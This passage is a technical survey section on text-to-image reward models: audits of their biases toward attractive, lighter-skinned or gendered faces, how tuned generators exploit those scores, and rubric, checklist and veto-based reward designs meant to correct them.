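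Black and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The pictures came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human things may appear mostly as cartoons in the base model's training data, so matching the prompt better also brings in that style. Alternatively, they suggest, LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily than photographs, in which case the reward itself favoured cartoons. The tuned weights are compatible with both explanations, so telling them apart would require testing the reward separately, for instance by giving LLaVA a photograph and a drawing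 of the same scene.

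## What image reward models reward

A reward model gives a picture a number and no reasons, but anyone who can run it can experiment on it. The experimenter changes one attribute of a picture, holds the rest fixed and records how far the score moves. Write $x$ for the original picture and $x_{a,\delta}$ for the same picture with attribute $a$ changed by an amount $\delta$. The experiment measures

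$$\Delta r = r(c,\, x_{a,\delta}) - r(c,\, x),$$

with the same prompt $c$ both times. A single picture proves little, because a beard may suit one face and spoil another, so an audit repeats the edit on many pictures and correlates the score with $\delta$. The correlation tells how consistently the score follows the attribute, not how many points the attribute is worth. Since reward models share no unit, this makes it easier to compare them.

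It is hard to change one attribute of an image while holding the rest fixed. Software can brighten a picture by an exact amount, but a network that makes a face look older may also dull the skin or blur the hair, and the score may change because of those side effects rather than the apparent age. Researchers therefore also use real photographs, or pictures generated from prompts that differ in one word, though neither fully eliminates the problem.

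### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues ran such an audit on faces. They took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a photograph collection with labels for 40 attributes such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They used a diffusion autoencoder, which can regenerate a face with one attribute turned up or down, to edit every attribute on every face at four random strengths. Seven networks then scored the resulting 16,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a face". Five were reward models trained on human preferences, including MPS. The other two were controls: CLIP, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates a picture without using the prompt.

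| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Strongest correlation | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | yes | attractive, 0.68 | chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | yes | attractive, 0.64 | young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | yes | attractive, 0.52 | oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | yes | attractive, 0.49 | pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | yes | narrow eyes, −0.39 | wearing necklace, −0.34 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | no | blond hair, 0.37 | pointy nose, 0.35 |
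| CLIP | no | heavy makeup, −0.33 | bushy eyebrows, 0.33 |

For ImageReward, "attractive" came fourth, with a correlation of 0.30. Among the 400 images edited for attractiveness, the strength of the edit accounts for 9% of the variation in ImageReward's scores (the square of the correlation), compared with 46% for HPSv2.1.

Youth, an oval face and arched eyebrows also rank high for PickScore, but they are probably part of what people mean by an attractive face, so these are not separate findings. Mannering and colleagues also concede that the editing network may have changed more than attractiveness, such as image quality. They therefore tested unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models with real photographs in its training data. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with the attractiveness labels in each of two photograph collections. They also regressed the scores on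 all 40 CelebA-HQ attributes, raising a penalty that forces weak predictors out one by one. "Attractive" was the last to drop out, at a penalty of 0.63, and the second to last, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25.

Another objection is that "a photo of a face" gives a reward model little to judge except the face. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each edited image, the correlation between reward scores and attractiveness generally shrank, and for ImageReward it vanished. The correlation was also much weaker in ordinary generated pictures. Mannering and colleagues had five generators make 50,000 faces from detailed descriptions, and within each generator's output the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Attractiveness therefore explains at most about an eighth of the variation in those scores. But preference tuning adjusts the generator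 thousands of times to raise the score, so a weak but consistent tendency to reward attractiveness may be enough to change its output substantially.

### What happens when a generator pursues the score

Mannering and colleagues tuned two image generators for three passes over the training data: Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp (a close relative of DRaFT), and a small face generator on PickScore with DRaFT itself. After each pass, they used a separate network, trained on people's attractiveness labels for photographs, to rate 5,000 pictures. Predicted attractiveness rose in both models, and the faces became noticeably younger and more feminine. Before tuning, the face generator also produced people of several races. Afterwards, it often produced a white face from the same starting noise that had previously produced a non-white one.

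Either the reward or the tuning algorithm could be at fault. ReNO removes the algorithm's effect on the weights, because it leaves them unchanged and adjusts only the starting noise to raise the reward score. The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and its faces averaged 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with the reward model HPSv2.1, they averaged 0.87. The reward score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the reward model's input included the word "unattractive" throughout. In a smaller run of 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male.

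A reward model that overrides the prompt in this way may be poor at checking it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) found that no existing reward model trained on human preferences was good at both predicting preferences and visual reasoning. VQAScore, which has no preference training, had the opposite weakness. It scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. It averaged 79.2% on tests of visual understanding but predicted only 56.8% of the human choices in ImageReward's data.

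*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO on a wider range of people, running it on three generators with prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike" that varied gender, race and 35 everyday situations. A classifier judged whether each picture was sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, and a segmentation network measured bare skin as a share of the visible person. PickScore caused the largest increases in both. The rate of unsafe pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Part of this difference may come from the generators, which can only produce what they have learned. Another plausible source is PickScore's training dataset, Pick-a-Pic, in which an earlier audit had found child sexual abuse material.

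In a further experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named only an occupation. To start with varied people, they searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman for "photo of a doctor", and then used ReNO to raise the picture's reward score. They classified race by comparing each picture's CLIP representation with the average for each racial group in photos of people who had stated their own race. Of the pictures initially classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

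The direction of the reward matters. When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. This suggests that the unusual starting noise found by such a search does not by itself return the picture to the generator's default doctor. The percentages are less reliable as a ranking of reward models. The experiment multiplied the HPS score by 5, ImageReward's by 1 and CLIP's by 0.01, and because the scores have no common unit, we can't tell whether these weights gave the models equal influence. HPS also starts from CLIP, the same kind of network that classified the results, so the optimisation may have changed the classification more than the person's visible appearance. This is less of a concern for ImageReward, which starts from BLIP.

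Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored existing sets of matched pictures that differ mainly in race and gender, though earrings, facial hair or backgrounds sometimes differ too. HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. VQAScore ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions but significantly lower for unflattering ones. For occupations, the score gap between women and men tracked their shares of the workforce in US labour statistics.

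The direction of the gender shift differs across studies. HPSv2.1 made faces more feminine in Mannering and colleagues' experiments, whereas ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men in the occupation experiment. Findings about one reward model and one kind of prompt should not be applied to others without a new test.

### Brightness, detail and colour

Reward models also differ in the styles they reward. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and tuned the generator on these pairs with DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet (a U-Net) and FLUX.1 Fill (a transformer). They kept the rest of the training the same, so differences between the tuned versions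 of a generator come from the reward model.

Tuning on HPSv2's choices led to bright light, rich detail and vivid colours. PickScore's choices led the opposite way, to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Shen and colleagues judged this from example pictures and did not measure it, although brightness is one attribute that an audit could edit exactly. The effect on quality depended on the generator. These are GPT-4's ratings on one of the two test sets:

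| Who chose the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| chance | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| average rank over all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so training with HPSv2 made them too vibrant, while training with PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures are plain and improved more with HPSv2. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, and GPT-4's ratings may reflect preferences of its own. Still, when Shen and colleagues kept adding training data chosen using HPSv2, the other reward models' scores kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. The reward models seem to share some preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence that a picture has improved.

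### Raters, instructions or backbone

A reward model's preference for attractive faces or for men can come from the people whose choices it was trained on, the instructions they followed, or the backbone, which is the pretrained network the reward model starts from. An audit of the finished reward model cannot separate these sources.

To test the raters, Mannering and colleagues had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and all of them then rated the faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, neither of which could contain a generator's errors. Participants tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive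 higher, whether they were asked to judge fidelity ($p = 0.0018$) or aesthetics ($p = 0.0006$). Rankings were more weakly linked to trustworthiness and showed no link to familiarity.

So some of this comes from the raters. The study does not establish exactly how much, because people rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces and may have adjusted one answer to match the other. A flattering portrait may also be a better photograph, and someone who ranks it higher for its lighting would look biased in this analysis.

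Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When generated faces competed with less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. But the attractiveness gap was 34 points on the 100-point scale in the first contest and 10 in the second. If the effect is proportional to the gap, roughly 105 of the 124 Elo points come from attractiveness and the rest from something else that participants liked in the generated faces. Mannering and colleagues selected these contests to show a vulnerability, so the results don't measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

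The wording of the ranking instructions also matters. Attractiveness counted for more among participants who ranked by aesthetic preference than among those who ranked by fidelity ($p = 0.028$), so a developer could reduce the bias, but not remove it, by asking a different question. Wording may also explain ImageReward's low correlation, since its instructions put the least weight on taste. However, ImageReward also has a different backbone from PickScore and HPSv2.1, and its annotators wrote descriptions and gave separate quality ratings before ranking. Isolating the effect of wording would require two reward models with the same backbone, trained on the same pictures ranked under different instructions.

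PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from CLIP, so auditing CLIP itself can show what they inherited from it. Attractiveness is the attribute that correlates most strongly with both models' scores, but it is not among the top five for CLIP. Their preference for attractiveness therefore seems to come mostly from the preference training.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, made the same comparison for gender and traced the bias from human choices to a tuned video generator, using reward models and preference data made for images. They first looked for pairs in the preference data in which one picture shows a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, the data behind HPSv2.0, people favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18. Counted by activity, this is weak evidence, because coin tosses would give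 a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic.

Next, Cai and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each combination of gender, ethnicity and activity, and scored them with prompts that left out the gender. They standardized the scores and subtracted the average for women from the average for men. Finally, they tuned the video generator on each reward model and had three vision-language models classify the people in its videos. The last two rows of the table show reward models that Cai and colleagues trained, and the shares of men are calculated from the bias scores they report.

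| Reward model | Score for men minus score for women | Men in the tuned model's videos |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | | 90% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | not tuned |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

HPSv2.0 differs from its backbone by 0.67, so its preference for men arose in preference training. PickScore and HPSv2.1 hardly differ from CLIP, yet tuning on them sharply reduced the share of men. Tuning on plain CLIP might have done the same, so without that comparison the change cannot be attributed to the preference data. Auditing a reward model's scores is also a poor way to predict how much tuning on it will change the generator. In the table, HPSv2.1's slight preference for women changed the generator more than the much stronger preference in the last row.

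That row and the one above it are the cleanest evidence in the study. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs in which the two pictures show the same activity and ethnicity but differ in gender. They marked the man as the winner in every pair for one reward model, and the woman for the other. Both models had the same backbone and pictures, so the labels alone account for the gap between 98% and 65%. The experiment shows that labels can cause such a gap, but it doesn't measure the effect of real preference data, which are never so one-sided.

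The two larger audits disagree on race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both scored White people slightly below the average of seven ethnic groups. One study used mostly matched faces with prompts about character and occupation, and the other used generated scenes of people baking or cycling. Both results may hold for the pictures and prompts each study used.

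### Correcting the score

If raters cannot help favouring attractive faces, one can try to subtract the preference afterwards. Mannering and colleagues replace the score $S$ with

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1 ,$$

where $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose the two constants to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S).$$

The mutual information $I(A;\hat S)$ measures how much one could learn about the new score from attractiveness, and it is zero if the two are independent. If the score rises by half a point from the least to the most attractive face, setting $\beta_0$ to −0.5 would remove that trend, but the first term penalizes changes to the scores, so the solution is somewhat closer to zero. For each generator, 1,000 pictures were enough to set the constants. On the remaining 9,000 from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness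 and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09, and across all five generators and four reward models no correlation above 0.11 remained.

The correction needs a network that predicts attractiveness, so it inherits whatever that network's annotators believed about beauty. It may also remove useful information, because misshapen eyes make a face less attractive and the picture worse, so part of the original correlation is justified. Mannering and colleagues tested the correction on scores but did not use it to tune a generator.

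Shen and colleagues average nine rankings, a method that needs no list of known biases and did well on both of their generators. But averaging cancels only opposing preferences, such as those of HPSv2 and PickScore for brightness. Attractiveness came first in four of the five preference-trained models in the face audit, and averaging those four would preserve that preference. Other developers replace the overall score with a checklist of named properties.

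### Finding preferences nobody thought to test

Every audit so far began with a suspicion about faces, gender or brightness. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead use an algorithm to find candidate attributes in the preference data. They developed the method for text, where each example contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them.

A network first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the method subtracts one embedding from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with a dictionary of only 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in words what separates the answers. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the method discards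 the feature if the results do not match its actual strengths. The last step is a regression that predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the difference between the answers, and $\ell$ is the difference in their length. The regression includes $\ell$ because people often prefer longer answers. The coefficient $\beta_j$ then measures how strongly feature $j$ is associated with an answer being chosen.

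The steps before the regression, which don't use people's choices, show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. These are the ways in which the two answers differ often enough for anyone to express a preference. Expressed preferences are what people then choose. The distinction also applies to images. If both portraits in every pair were of young people, a reward model could not learn from the data to favour youth.

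On seven text datasets, the features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched an active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. In LMArena's text votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 examples where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other capabilities did not decline.

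The features are correlations and can mislead. In another dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the gap may not reflect hostility to environmentalism. They point out that a model trained on such data may still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability. An edit audit would be the natural follow-up, since it can show whether a reward model did learn this.

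Nobody appears to have applied this method to image preferences yet. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) groups image preferences into neighbourhoods using two existing scores, one from ImageReward and one from an aesthetic predictor. The scores only partly overlap, with a correlation of 0.68 across images, and neither explains a choice in words. An older alternative for text, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose written principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* did, and the older method missed the harmful preferences in the LMArena votes.

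Little in the procedure is specific to text. One could subtract the embeddings of two images instead of two answers, have a vision-language model describe the features, and control for brightness where the text version controls for length. Such a study could only find features that the embedding captures. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, and an image embedding might fail to capture that a hand has six fingers.

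## Training on named attributes instead of one overall score

An audit recovers a reward model's preferences after the fact, and usually only the ones somebody thought to test. Developers can instead build the reward out of named judgements, so that anyone can read its contents before training begins. The usual form is a weighted sum:

$$r(c,x) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(c,x) .$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to one question about the picture $x$ and the prompt $c$, such as whether the hands look right, and $w_i$ is the weight of that answer. If the weight for hands is 0.5, changing the answer from "no" (0) to "yes" (1) raises the reward by 0.5. The weights usually come from a regression on people's choices, similar to the one Movva and colleagues used for text.

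### Checklists with weights

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested an early version of this approach for images, the concept-bottleneck reward model. One network predicts twelve attributes from a picture and its prompt, and a linear formula combines them into a score. The picture can influence the score only through these twelve numbers, which form the bottleneck. Eight describe the picture itself, such as how bright, photorealistic or distorted it is, and four describe how well it matches the objects, attributes, actions and relations in the prompt. Existing AI models supplied the attribute values for training, and people gave only overall ratings, nine for each of about 5,000 pictures.

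An ordinary network trained directly on the overall ratings predicted held-out ratings better than the bottleneck did. But when people compared pictures selected by the two reward models, they preferred the ordinary network's selection only slightly more often, in 25.6% of comparisons versus 24.9% for the bottleneck's. They were unsure in the rest.

Collins and colleagues then replaced people's ratings with ratings from an artificial rule that used three of the attributes: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A bottleneck built on those three predicted the ratings better than the ordinary network did. Adding the other five picture attributes made little difference, but using only those five made the predictions much worse. Named attributes therefore help if the list includes the ones that affect the ratings, but with real people nobody knows in advance which ones those are.

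Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, used a much longer list. Annotators answered about 60 yes/no questions on each of 48,000 images, and a vision-language model learned to give the same answers. A logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs then set the weights. The resulting score predicted 81.7% of the choices in HPSv2's test data, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 itself and 79.8% for PickScore, so the readable form cost little accuracy on this test. These are some of the questions:

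| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Does the image avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Is the human face very beautiful? | −0.046 | 0 |

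The weight for matching the prompt is larger than all the other weights combined, which add up to 2.24. However, a large weight does not always mean a large influence. The second-largest weight belongs to a question that almost every picture passes, so it rarely affects which of two pictures scores higher.

### Rules written from preference pairs

VisionReward uses the same questions to score every picture, but logo and portrait prompts call for different criteria. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to write the criteria for each comparison. Given a prompt and two pictures, the model lists a few criteria, assigns them weights that sum to one and describes what each score from 0 to 4 would mean. It then scores both pictures on every criterion, and the picture with the higher weighted sum wins. The 9-billion-parameter version agreed with experts on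 72.0% of the pairs in MMRB2, a benchmark of pictures from recent generators.

The model learned this from 31,835 preference pairs, for which a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote example criteria and scores. Kan and colleagues told Gemini which picture had won and discarded any example whose weighted scores favoured the loser. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reproduce Gemini's score gaps on each criterion. If Gemini scored the pictures 3 and 1, the model earns a reward of 0.875 on that criterion for scores of 2 and 1, but 0.0625 for scores of 1 and 2, which reverse the order.

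The filter thus checks whether the final preferences match people's choices, but not whether the reasons do. If a person chose a picture for its warm light and Gemini attributed the choice to composition, the example would still pass because the preferred picture is the same. The model also receives both pictures as input when it writes its criteria, so the weights can depend on the pictures as well as on the prompt.

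Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead looked for one fixed list of rules that applies to every prompt. They needed only 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash examined each pair, explained why the winner might have won and turned the explanation into general rules. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judged every picture against every rule, and its probability of answering "yes" became the score. The weights minimise

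$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_k \log \sigma\Bigl(z_k \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_{jk}\Bigr),$$

where $\Delta s_{jk}$ is the difference between the two pictures of pair $k$ on rule $j$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the person chose the first picture and −1 otherwise. The first term forces the weights of redundant rules to zero. The program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that they rank in the wrong order, asks Gemini which rule is missing and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

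Rules learned from HPSv3's data predicted 62.5% of the choices in MMRB2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, which had trained on more than a million pairs. On HPSv3's own test data, the rules predicted 63.9% and HPSv3 predicted 74.0%. The short list of rules therefore seems to generalize better to new kinds of pictures, but it misses much of what a large reward model can learn about the annotators who labeled its training data. It is also slower to use, since the judge has to run once per rule on every picture.

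The main benefit is that a developer can read the list of weighted rules before using it. In the set learned from HPSv3's data, the largest weight, 1.52, goes to realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts atmosphere and composition above literal accuracy when doing so makes the picture look much better. The rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more appealing has a weight of only 0.02. A developer who wants a generator to follow prompts could delete the 0.76 rule or raise the 0.02 weight before training starts, which isn't possible with HPSv3's single score.

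### How readable the reward really is

Training uses only the weighted sum of the judge's answers, so a rule with twice the weight adds twice as much reward for the same change in the judge's answer. The weights therefore describe the reward, but they are much weaker evidence of why people chose the pictures they did.

In VisionReward's regression, avoiding very coarse details has a weight of zero, even though it correlates with preference almost as strongly as avoiding blur. People may still dislike coarse details. Pictures with coarse details are often blurry or fragmented too, and if two answers always changed together, weights of 0.3 and 0, 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 and 0.15 would predict the same choices. The regression even gave some desirable properties negative weights. Xu and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the answers and set those weights to zero. Kao and colleagues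 allow only positive weights, which raised accuracy on MMRB2 from 59.2% to 60.1% in one comparison. These restrictions make the list easier to read, but they don't show which attributes cause people's choices. That would require changing a single attribute in a picture and asking people to choose again.

Another difficulty is that the answers still come from an opaque vision-language model. In a test on VisionReward's own questions, its judge was right about 80% of the time overall but only 26% of the time on whether hands were essentially correct, which is worse than a coin toss. The hands question has a weight of zero, so these errors don't affect the score, but similar errors could occur on questions that do count.

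The judge's errors can also bring back a preference that the list seems to exclude. VisionReward gives no weight to a beautiful face, but attractiveness would still raise the reward if the judge is more likely to rate an attractive face as free of errors, or a picture containing one as clear. VisionReward could then share the bias that Mannering and colleagues found in other reward models. An edit audit could test each question separately to show where the preference enters, which an audit of one overall score could not do.

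Some of the rules that Kao and colleagues learned don't describe a property of a picture. One, with a weight of 0.61, is to treat a missing environment as a worse failure than badly rendered text. The judge evaluates one picture at a time, and no single picture can satisfy or break a rule about how to weigh two failures. The judge must be scoring something else, perhaps whether the picture looks good overall. If so, the readable score still includes part of the old unexplained one.

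The list also depends on the judge. When the larger Qwen3-VL-32B judged pictures from the same preference dataset, the top rule was detailed textures, at 2.03, followed by the requested emotional expressions, at 1.39. Neither topped the smaller judge's list. The list therefore reflects the judge and the rules Gemini happened to propose, as well as the voters.

### The Arena recipe

The most detailed test of named rewards on current generators is the recipe behind the two leaderboard results described earlier. Ban and colleagues kept an overall score and added named checks alongside it.

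The overall score comes from a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, the images' brightness, contrast and saturation were varied slightly and noise was added, so that the score would depend less on such superficial properties.

The Arena score was a poor guide on its own. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on it, the reward kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore. They measured quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the tuned model's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The best version tuned on the Arena score won 50.7% of these comparisons, and the best one tuned on PickScore won 46.1%. For faithfulness to the prompt, both win rates fell below 50% and kept declining. The pictures still looked good when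 the model was tuned on the Arena score, which suggests that it was trading requested content for visual appeal.

To prevent this, the recipe adds a faithfulness checklist. A language model breaks each of the 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for every generated picture. The questions depend on one another. For a mandala made of keys and other charms, one question is whether there are keys, and another is whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no keys, the second answer counts as "no". The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

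A generator can satisfy such a checklist by adding too much. Asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, one tuned model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The recipe therefore has a second checklist of constraints, such as having no unrequested objects or keeping the background plain when it should be. A gate, in this case a language model, decides which prompts are strict, meaning that they leave the generator little freedom. The constraints apply only to those prompts, about 3,100 of the 10,000. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the image open. Applying the constraints to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%. On 400 prompts, people agreed with the gate's decision 89.5% of the time.

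The three rewards have different scales, so the one with the widest spread would dominate a sum of the raw values. Ban and colleagues first subtract each reward's mean over the current batch and divide by its standard deviation. A value of 1.4 then means 1.4 standard deviations above average for any of the rewards, and the three values can be added with equal weights.

The last component came from examining 205 of the tuned model's failures. The model repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. One detector checks each picture for garbled text. The other compares the picture with the base model's version, because excessive photorealism is hard to judge from a single picture. A gate switches a detector off for prompts where the supposed fault would be legitimate.

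If a detector finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference reward. With $z_{\text{pref}}$ for the normalised preference score and $v$ equal to 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v \max(z_{\text{pref}},\, 0) .$$

A picture with a preference score of 1.4 and a faithfulness score of 0.3, made for a prompt without constraints, has a total of 1.7. If the detector finds garbled text, the preference score drops to zero and the total to 0.3. A preference score of −0.5 would stay the same whether or not the detector found garbled text. A clean picture gets no extra reward for being clean, so the generator cannot gain reward just by passing the detectors' checks. The win rate was 63.5% with this veto, compared with 52.6% when Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' outputs as another reward.

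The table shows how often each version beat the base model according to two automatic judges. All versions with a preference reward use the Arena score.

| Reward used to tune FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| preference, faithfulness and gated constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
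| the same, with detectors and veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The final model, which averages the LoRA updates of the versions with and without detectors, gained 69 Elo points over the base model on the public leaderboard. The version without detectors gained 57, and the 12-point difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 13 points in the final model's score. The veto was clearly better than adding the verdicts, but there is no good evidence that the detectors improved the result overall. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

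Only part of the recipe is interpretable, and the rest strongly affects the results. Training on faithfulness alone made the pictures much worse, washing out detail and dropping requested styles. When Ban and colleagues trained the preference model on about 10,000 votes instead of 5 million, the win rate with gated constraints fell from 64.2% to 53.7%. No named attribute in the recipe covers what the model learned from the other votes. The detectors catch only faults that somebody has already noticed.

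### Aiming the update at one attribute

A readable reward specifies what training rewards, but each update can also change anything correlated with it. Diffusion-DPO has this problem even when people choose between images for a single reason, because the preferred and rejected images usually differ in many other ways. Three methods try to make the attribute the only difference training can learn from.

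Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, built preference pairs that isolate the spelling of text in images. They asked the generator Imagen 3 for one wide picture with two panels on the same background. One panel contained a correctly spelled word, such as "TASTE", and the other a misspelling, such as "TASTN". They cut the picture in two, used Gemini 2.5 to check that the backgrounds matched, and labeled the correctly spelled panel as the winner. This gave them 300 pairs without any human votes.

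Diffusion-DPO subtracts the loser's denoising error from the winner's. Split the gradient of each error into a part from the background, $g_{\text{bg}}$, and a part from the text. If both pictures receive the same noise, the background parts are nearly equal, so

$$(g_{\text{bg}} + g^w_{\text{text}}) - (g_{\text{bg}} + g^l_{\text{text}}) = g^w_{\text{text}} - g^l_{\text{text}} .$$

The update then comes almost entirely from the letters. Reddy and colleagues tuned two models on these pairs and used character-recognition software to read the text in pictures the models generated from 2,000 new prompts. They also trained Stable Diffusion XL on only the winning pictures, and with DPO on pairs whose backgrounds differed. The table gives the average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words requested.

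| Training | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| winners only | 0.72 | not tested |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.74 | not tested |
| Di3PO | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Ordinary DPO on pairs with different backgrounds made the text slightly worse, so matching the backgrounds seems to account for the improvement. The winning images came from a stronger generator, but training on them alone did not help, so simply copying that generator probably doesn't explain the improvement. The text is still poor, with about 65 errors per 100 words for Stable Diffusion XL.

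Matching the backgrounds cancels their contribution to the gradient, but the update can still change how the model draws them. Stable Diffusion XL is a U-Net, and its convolutions use the same weights at every position in the image, so an update computed from letters also changes the filters that draw faces and grass.

Complex Preference Optimization (CPO) works with many attributes at once. In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked painting experts to build a tree of criteria with seven main branches, including composition, colour and brushwork, that end in 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes. An AI system then labelled 10,277 paintings with these attributes. A painting can have both positive and negative labels. For example, it may use a circular composition well but fail to break up the circle's closed outline. An ordinary preference pair would label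 the whole painting a winner or a loser.

CPO avoids this in two stages. First, Meng and colleagues fine-tune a generator on the paintings with the attributes written into the prompts, so that this expert model learns what the labels look like. Next, they add noise to a painting and have the expert model make two predictions from the same noisy latent, one based mainly on the painting's positive attributes and the other mainly on its negative ones. These predictions serve as the winner and loser in a DPO-style loss. The model being trained receives only the content description, so it learns to apply the positive attributes even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

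At first the loser's term dominated the training, much as it does in plain Diffusion-DPO. Meng and colleagues limited the size of its gradient without changing its direction, which made training more than ten times faster. Both predictions start from the same painting, so they cannot differ in subject or background by accident, as two separate pictures can. But the expert model learns what an attribute means from the labelled paintings. If most paintings labelled as having good brushwork were landscapes, its prediction for good brushwork might lean towards landscapes.

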